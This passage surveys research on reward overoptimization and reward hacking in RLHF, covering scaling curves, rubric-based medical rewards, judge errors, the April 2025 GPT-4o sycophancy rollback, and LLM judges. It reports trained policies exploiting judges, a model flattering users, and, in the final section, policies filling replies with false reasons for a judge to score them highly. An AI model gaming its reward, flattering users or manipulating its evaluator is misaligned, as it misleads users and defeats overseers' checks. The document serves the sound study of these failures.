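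In both curves, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly the gain fades with distance. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first curve becomes d − 0.1d².

| Distance d | Gain, αd | Loss, βd² | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.625 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The slope, 1 − 0.2d, is zero at d = 5, where the score peaks at 2.5. At d = 10 all the improvement is gone. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion replies to each prompt, so nobody would see the score fall with a real reward model that had these values. Gao and colleagues saw declines with best-of-n at much shorter distances.

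The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger d for the same improvement, so the same d can mean very different amounts of optimization under the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

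Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline by themselves. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A reply that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true quality 1 point above average, so a higher score still predicts a better reply. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The Reddit reward models had a bias of this kind. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges preferred it about 76% of the time.

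Better reward models delayed the decline. Larger ones had a lower β, and more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one and peaked at almost the same distance. This is some evidence against the worry that a stronger learner will exploit a flawed reward sooner, but the researchers tried only two policy sizes and warned that much more capable systems might manipulate the reward deliberately.

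Using a gold reward makes these measurements possible because one model's scores then define quality. This leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they or the developers want.

### What later work found about the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fitted methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, so overoptimization persists even without a separate reward model.

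Other results show that a flawed reward does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every reply correctly, so picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set does no harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four possible patterns for best-of-n: true quality may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

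Their theorem rules out more than one turning point, but it is too broad as stated because it allows any relation between the score and true quality. Suppose the replies in the bottom half by score are bad, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are good, those from there to the 99.9th are bad, and the top thousandth are good. The chance of getting a good reply is 40% with a single reply, about 60% with the best of 4, only about 5% with the best of 50, and more than 99% with the best of 5,000. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if average true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for finding the best n, but it needs examples whose true quality someone has judged.

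*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-reward experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how much a given number of comparisons can improve a policy. In its theory, the best achievable gain grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. This form fitted the results closely, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern held even when a third of the labels were reversed at random. Raters' inconsistency may therefore be less of an obstacle than the slow gains from collecting more comparisons. But the experiment did not test biases that raters share, such as a liking for long answers, and none of its labels came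 from humans.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings to predict, before any optimization, how large the gain would be. Their formula is Ad + Bd², with d defined as above. It has the same form as the best-of-n curve, except that B can also be positive. They estimated A and B from items that several people had rated, then tested the prediction on other items. It was more accurate than a prediction based only on how consistent the raters were, because the gain also depends on whether raters prefer the replies that the reward scores highest. The tests covered KL divergences only up to 0.1, far below those of the Reddit summarizers, and in a trial with real training the gain was about half the idealized one.

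### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty is the most familiar remedy. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings, and later results are mixed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a well-chosen KL penalty usually beat no penalty. Usually better still was a different penalty that steers training away from solutions where small changes to the policy matter a lot. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which used language-model judges in a similar design, found reward hacking at every penalty strength it tested.

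In theory, the penalty's value depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if very large errors are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward by producing a few hugely overrated replies, while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful. The reward models they examined did not seem to make such errors, but future ones might.

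*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad reward without improving the reward. Some recent large training runs have dropped it. One run cited in the paper checked answers with fixed rules, which made it less important to keep the policy close to the starting model.

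An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the idea in the gold-reward setting. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three models give one reply 4, 4 and 1, and another reply 2.8 each. The first reply has the higher average, 3 to 2.8. The second scores higher if the lowest score counts, 2.8 to 1, or if the penalty is half the variance, 2.8 to 2.

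None of these rules helps when all the models make the same mistake. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better when their members come from separate pre-training runs than when they share one, but some failures are common to every member. For example, the members may all overrate length if they learned from raters who liked long answers.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from a reply's score when the reply looks unlike typical ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that, with this penalty, quality kept improving as best-of-n chose from more replies. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, and train the reward model on the kinds of replies it now has to score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced over-optimisation in simulations, with most of the benefit coming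 in the first three rounds. However, developers have to pay for human judgement again in each round.

### The GPT-4o update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that too much of this training can also make a chatbot wordy, rigid or sycophantic even when no measured score falls. OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind came in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Three days later it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

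OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and that this update had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published no experiment that isolates their effects, so the thumbs data is a likely contributor but not a proven cause.

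Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Those trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so they were poorly suited to revealing the reward's flaw. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

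Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would treat problems of personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to let volunteers try some models earlier, and to focus more on users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback. OpenAI did not blame the learning algorithm in either account. In the second, it called choosing the right set of reward signals "a difficult question", and most of the changes concern how people judge a model before release.

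## Medical and scientific answers: rewards from checklists

A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, written in advance, that a judge checks each answer against. It states the reasons for preferring one answer to another, which a rater comparing two answers does not have to give. Rubrics suit medicine and science because many parts of a good answer are matters of fact, even though no program can check the whole answer.

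### From a checklist to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 scientific ones. They gave a language model each question with a reference answer and asked it to write a rubric, because rubrics written by experts, though ideal, are scarce and expensive to produce. The language model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The average rubric had 7.5 criteria.

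One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with a dangerous excess of acid in his blood should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, he needs 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical quantity) in total but should get only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose a model recommends all 780 mEq in four hours without mentioning the risk. The table shows how this reply scores under the weights that the researchers assigned to the four labels.

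| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
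| Interprets the blood result that measures the acid excess | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Does not give the full amount without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, here 2.0 ÷ 5.3, or about 0.38. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. With implicit aggregation, the designer doesn't have to choose numerical weights but can't see how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

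### What the rubrics added

The researchers trained with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. In their simplest baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Some criteria carry negative points, so an answer that earns 6 of 10 available points and loses 3 for a penalty scores 0.3.

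The best rubric reward beat the simple rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, both in relative terms. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Rubrics written for each question did better than a generic rubric that applied the same criteria, such as concision and correctness, to every answer.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning what that particular judge scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key, but it is weak evidence about medical advice.

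A second experiment compared ways of obtaining the rubric. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
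| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the plain rating raised the score by about eight points, and adding both raised it by twelve. With the algorithm fixed, the choice of reward changed the result by half. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' own, which suggests that experts don't have to write such a reward criterion by criterion. The method still needed good answers to start from.

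In another comparison, removing the importance labels that set the weights raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to write because this requires predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

### Vague questions and vague criteria

A rubric can only be as specific as its question. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what level of testosterone is safe for men. So many different answers would be acceptable that no rubric could list everything a good one might contain. Rubrics for such questions usually use a vague criterion instead.

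The researchers illustrate the difference with a question about why water expands when it freezes. One criterion requires "a scientifically accurate explanation", so the judge has to work out what that is. A better criterion is that the answer mentions hydrogen bonding, which the judge only has to look for. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, four judges' agreement with a reference judge averaged 0.72 on criteria that stated the required content and 0.61 on criteria that relied on the judge to know it. However, only 59 of the 5,386 verdicts concerned the vaguer type.

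Simply asking a model to narrow the question did not work. The model turned the testosterone question into one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the resulting rubric required that exact figure and its source. All four sample answers failed all six criteria, so they received the same reward and gave GRPO no training signal.

QUBRIC instead collects key points from several stronger models' answers and builds a specific situation around one or two of them. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter with a level of 1,450 nanograms per decilitre. The criteria could then include things to look for, such as ruling out natural causes, and 10 of the 13 criteria separated the four answers. A final filter keeps questions that the starting policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

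Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 rewritten questions, drawn from general requests rather than medicine. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 71.0 on difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a judge compares replies. Training with rubrics for the original questions lowered the score slightly, to 68.6, while training instead with the rewritten questions and their rubrics raised it to 76.5.

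The method makes a task easier to check partly by changing the task. People ask vague questions, and sometimes the best reply is to ask what they mean. A model that trains only on complete cases gets no practice at asking for clarification. But QUBRIC did not rewrite the ArenaHard prompts, so the gain on them shows that at least some of what the model learned carried over to ordinary requests.

### When the judge accepts too much

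A rubric score can rise without a real improvement because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to measure these two problems separately.

They trained four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, two on medical questions and two on scientific ones. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. In each field, one copy was trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. Any gap between the panel's score and the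 training judge's score therefore came from how the panel and the judge applied the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the share is 40%.

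With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share rose similarly with the weak judge when the researchers trained models of 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions.

These percentages do not measure how much the answers worsened. The share of wrong credits can rise even if their number does not, because genuine improvements become rarer as training goes on. The panel's score for the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 before training to a peak of 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score at step 450 was 0.316. On these measures, training with the weak judge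 still left the model better than it started, but the later steps made it worse, and a better judge would have brought larger gains.

The judges had differed less when marking a fixed set of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts' pass-or-fail verdicts, using a measure of accuracy that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2 and the panel members between 79.7 and 80.9. This modest difference became a large one once a policy was learning which mistakes the judge makes.

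A language model sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the error:

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a criterion that required several things. In the bicarbonate example, one criterion asks for the calculation and the lower dose. A judge that credits the calculation alone raises the risky answer's reward from 0.38 to 0.51.
- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had said it. An answer that recommends a small first dose might get credit for explaining why, although it gives no reason.
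- In 29%, the judge accepted something related in place of the required point. One criterion asks an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and so dilutes the blood. A careless judge might accept any remark about blood in pregnancy.

Both judges already had instructions to fail a criterion if any required part was missing. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

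Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to show how much harm any one does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a test environment called CHERRL. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and recorded the judge's original score separately. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

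The policy began to exploit that bonus at about step 460 and a bonus for phrases of blessing at step 68. Across six such runs, the policy tended to discover a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature was more common in good answers early in training. In two other runs the policy did not exploit the bonus, so a flaw in a judge does not always affect the result.

### When the rubric leaves something out

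Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
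| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The researchers suspect that the rubrics encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Training raised the model's score on the content criteria from 27.6% to 42.5%, but its score on the criteria for errors and unwanted material slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The evidence is a correlation, because the researchers did not train a model on a more balanced rubric.

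The 78.4% also depends on how the panel judged the answers. The judging models had no rubric for each question, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. They rated factual correctness by the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long would lose marks even if its error rate were the same. In the researchers' analysis, answers that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. More false statements are still worse for a patient, but part of the reversal comes from a decision about how much to penalize length.

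The reversal was weaker on HealthBench's conversations. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02, and a majority of the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts that did not end in a tie.

The study also measured how much seeing the rubric helps a model. When the researchers put the medical criteria in the prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 by the panel's marking, compared with 0.25 when it saw only the question. The model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without seeing the criteria. The untrained model could therefore already meet most of the criteria once it knew them, and training had to teach it to infer them from the question alone.

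### Repairing the judge

Using a stronger judge is the most direct way to reduce wrong credits. It also limited the damage to overall quality. When GPT-5.4 rated answers without a rubric, the medical model's score fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Judges that reason at length before marking are another option, but better judges usually cost more, and every answer sampled in training must be judged.

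A developer with a weak judge can also stop training before the answers get worse. The judge's own score can't be used to decide when, because it keeps rising even as the answers decline. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal in the policy instead. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same words would have been without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop without calling an expensive judge.

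In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the cheap judge and the original criteria but left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge scored all answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. A trick such as opening every answer with a tidy summary earned points for organization only at steps that kept that criterion. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations, and ResearchQA, a collection of research questions. The scores come from a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

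| Test | Criteria left out | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the medical test, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a higher score than the late average with dropout. The benefit also varied with model size. Leaving out half the criteria made no difference to the late medical score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from a single run.

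Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward clear organization and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, the reward for organization disappears only 25% of the time. Leaving them out together raises that to 50%. A version that grouped similar criteria in this way did better in both fields and at every model size.

Dropout makes the judge's errors harder to exploit. It does not add criteria missing from the rubric, and averaged over many steps, it rewards the same things as the full rubric.

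### Repairing the specification

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the harm to the weighted sum. For example, a rubric might have one critical criterion worth 5 points and four minor ones worth 2 each, for a total of 13. Answer A meets the critical criterion and one minor one, so it scores 7/13 (0.54). Answer B misses the critical criterion but meets all four minor ones, so it scores 8/13 (0.62), and training favours it.

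A critical weight above 6 would put A ahead of B, and one above 8 would outweigh all the minor criteria together. With twenty minor criteria, the critical weight would have to exceed 40 to do the same, and the others would then hardly count. Minor points are also often easier to earn. Deciding whether someone needs an ambulance can take much more medical reasoning than reminding them to drink water.

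The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical rubrics, using a weighted sum of the rubric scores as the reward. They then scored its HealthBench answers on two measures. Coverage used the detailed criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness used separate criteria that physicians had agreed on for the main decision, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

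The paper's remedy is a protocol-level rubric. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

In the 13-point example, suppose the critical criterion shares a group with one minor criterion, and the other three minor criteria form a second group. If A met the minor criterion in the critical group, it keeps its 7/13 while B drops to 6/13, so A correctly ranks higher. If A met one of the other minor criteria, it completes neither group and scores 0, so B still ranks higher with 6/13. The choice of groups can therefore matter as much as the choice of weights.

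The next table compares the new rubric with other changes to the reward. Each trained model's score is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
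| Original criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the original criteria helped, and so did implicit aggregation, which matched the protocol-level rubric without any groups. Shorter answers and different weights hardly helped. Even the best of these rewards recovered less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its explanation as a rival to Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics leave out important failures, but its results are compatible with both. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the rewards changed. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the weighted sum, because no criterion prohibited it. The same edit lowered the score by 5.8 points under the protocol-level rubric, whose descriptions of failure include some of the missing prohibitions.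 Removing the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the weighted sum and 2.2 under the protocol-level rubric, so neither reward penalized that omission heavily.

With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Medical rubrics often gave credit for merely naming a relevant item. Science rubrics more often required a derivation, which a model cannot provide just by mentioning the topic, but they still rewarded material that nobody had requested.

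Imitation preserved appropriateness better than any of these rewards. The same model, trained to copy example answers released with RubricHub, scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as the protocol-level version on HealthBench. It did worse on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science. Imitation came last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, so its value may depend heavily on the example answers. For medical advice, at least, good examples may help more than a better way of adding up criteria.

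DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, produced the coverage and appropriateness scores, and another judge might have scored the answers differently. When comparing scientific answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model over the one trained with a weighted sum in only 1% of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90%. The conclusion is better supported in medicine, where both judges chose the untrained model more often, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

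Designers can also look for missing criteria before training begins. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion in a rubric, another to check that the flaw is real and serious, and a third to revise the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. For example, if a rubric's only criterion is that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia will pass, so the third model adds a criterion to catch that error.

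On nine collections of paired answers, the original rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, and the revised ones did so 77.1% of the time. The average number of criteria hardly changed. The gains were smaller when the researchers used the rubrics to train models on general chat. A 4-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, was 40.0% before training, 41.7% after training with the original rubrics and 42.4% after training with the revised ones.

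A search before training can miss tricks that the policy discovers later. Revising the rubric during training could catch them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step, along with adding criteria aimed at specific errors, but they tested neither. If a language model selects which flaws get a new criterion, its misjudgements will become part of the rubric.

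## General chat: a language model as the judge

Most requests to a chatbot come without a rubric or a reference answer. The simplest way to score the replies is to ask a language model how good each one is, or which of two is better. This can work even if the judge is no better at the task than the policy, because judging work is often easier than producing it. For example, many readers can tell a gripping story from a dull one but could not write a gripping one.

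### A model that judges its own stories

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this intuition by having a model write several stories for one prompt, compare every pair and pick the story that won most often. The model has a generation-verification gap if its picks are better on average than its stories overall. Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both had such a gap when GPT-5.2 judged the results. The gap grew with the number of stories to choose from and was wider for the larger model.

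This test is easy to pass. Suppose one story deserves a score of 0.4 and another 0.6, for an average of 0.5. A model that picks the better story only 60% of the time will average 0.52, which counts as a gap. Passing it shows that the model's judgement contains some useful information, but the judgement may still be poor.

Rubric Curriculum RL trains a model on this information. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares every pair on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. A story's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Every 100 training steps, another criterion joins the reward. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. With three criteria, a story that wins six comparisons on the newest criterion, and three and five on the older two, earns

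½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 5/7 ≈ 0.71

The researchers chose the interval after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. The next table separates the two parts of the method. In FictionBench, a writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 compares stories with the untrained model's. The last column gives the improvement over the untrained model on HealthBench after separate training on health conversations.

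| Criteria | How the judge marks | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the start | Score for each answer | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| All from the start | Comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported |
| Added in stages | Score for each answer | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Added in stages | Comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons produced most of the gain in fiction, while adding the criteria in stages produced most of it in health. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give a meaningful score when a criterion is nearly factual, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but that the clarity of a plot is easier to judge by comparison.

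The method needs no human ratings or stronger model, but people still had to write the criteria. The order of the criteria also affected the results. On FictionBench, three random orders produced win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%, a wider spread than the four points gained from staging. On HealthBench, a fixed list of 13 general criteria did slightly better than separate rubrics for each question, whereas Gunjal and colleagues had found the opposite with a different generic rubric.

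### When checking is harder than making

Like Wei's sudoku, many problems in computer science have solutions that are easier to check than to find, such as guessing a password. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that such examples come from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be much harder. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop.

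One commenter replied that a customer who wants a program that stops does not have to check every possible program, but can reject any that isn't obviously suitable and ask for another. The commenter added that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit.

Wentworth answered that asking for another attempt is a poor defence against an adversary, because an adversary looks for work that will fool the customer as well as the test. He thought reviewing seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. The commenter countered that delegating work requires only a reasonable chance of catching a problem. Other AI systems could also search for flaws, and a person can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out. Another participant objected that confirming each reported flaw does not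 show that none remain.

A policy can create the adversarial problem without intending to deceive, because training also reinforces replies that the judge overrates. These replies may look nothing like the ones the judge scored accurately before training. Motwani and colleagues measured the gap using stories from an untrained model, so they could not test this.

### Similar judges, different policies

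*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues, tests how well a judge's accuracy predicts its value in training. It follows Gao and colleagues' design for measuring over-optimisation, using scores from one strong model, the gold judge, as a stand-in for true quality. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. It scored replies to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 examples for training smaller judges.

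Some of the smaller judges learned to predict the score directly. Others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. They learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and then practised with GRPO. This practice had a checkable reward, because the gold score was known:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² ÷ 81

A judge that predicted 6 when the gold score was 8 earned about 0.95, and one that produced no valid score earned −1.

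The researchers then trained policies against each judge with the same GRPO procedure. They started from three small chat models, trained for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts. Nearly every policy eventually received close to the maximum score from its own judge, but the gold scores were very different. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 replies before any policy training, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

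| Judge | Size (billions of parameters) | Agreement | Did policies end with high gold scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the score directly | 14 | 87.8 | No |
| Predicts the score directly, with the gold judge's rubrics | 14 | 89.7 | No |
| Reasons, without having imitated the gold judge | 4 | 85.1 | No |
| Reasons, without having imitated the gold judge | 8 | 86.0 | No |
| Reasons, after imitating the gold judge | 4 | 85.9 | Yes |
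| Reasons, after imitating the gold judge | 8 | 89.3 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one of the lowest-scoring judges led to excellent gold scores. Among the judges that predicted scores directly, larger ones only delayed the decline. The 8-billion-parameter judge in the last row wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning on average before giving a score. A version that wrote only 43 led to more severe reward hacking.

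With the successful judges, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 replies from one of these policies, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same formula in all of them. The replies did not do what the user had asked and consisted mostly of false reasons for a judge to give them a high score. The researchers had seen such behaviour in early trials and had already added a warning about manipulation to the gold judge's instructions. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this formula, but that did not stop it from working.

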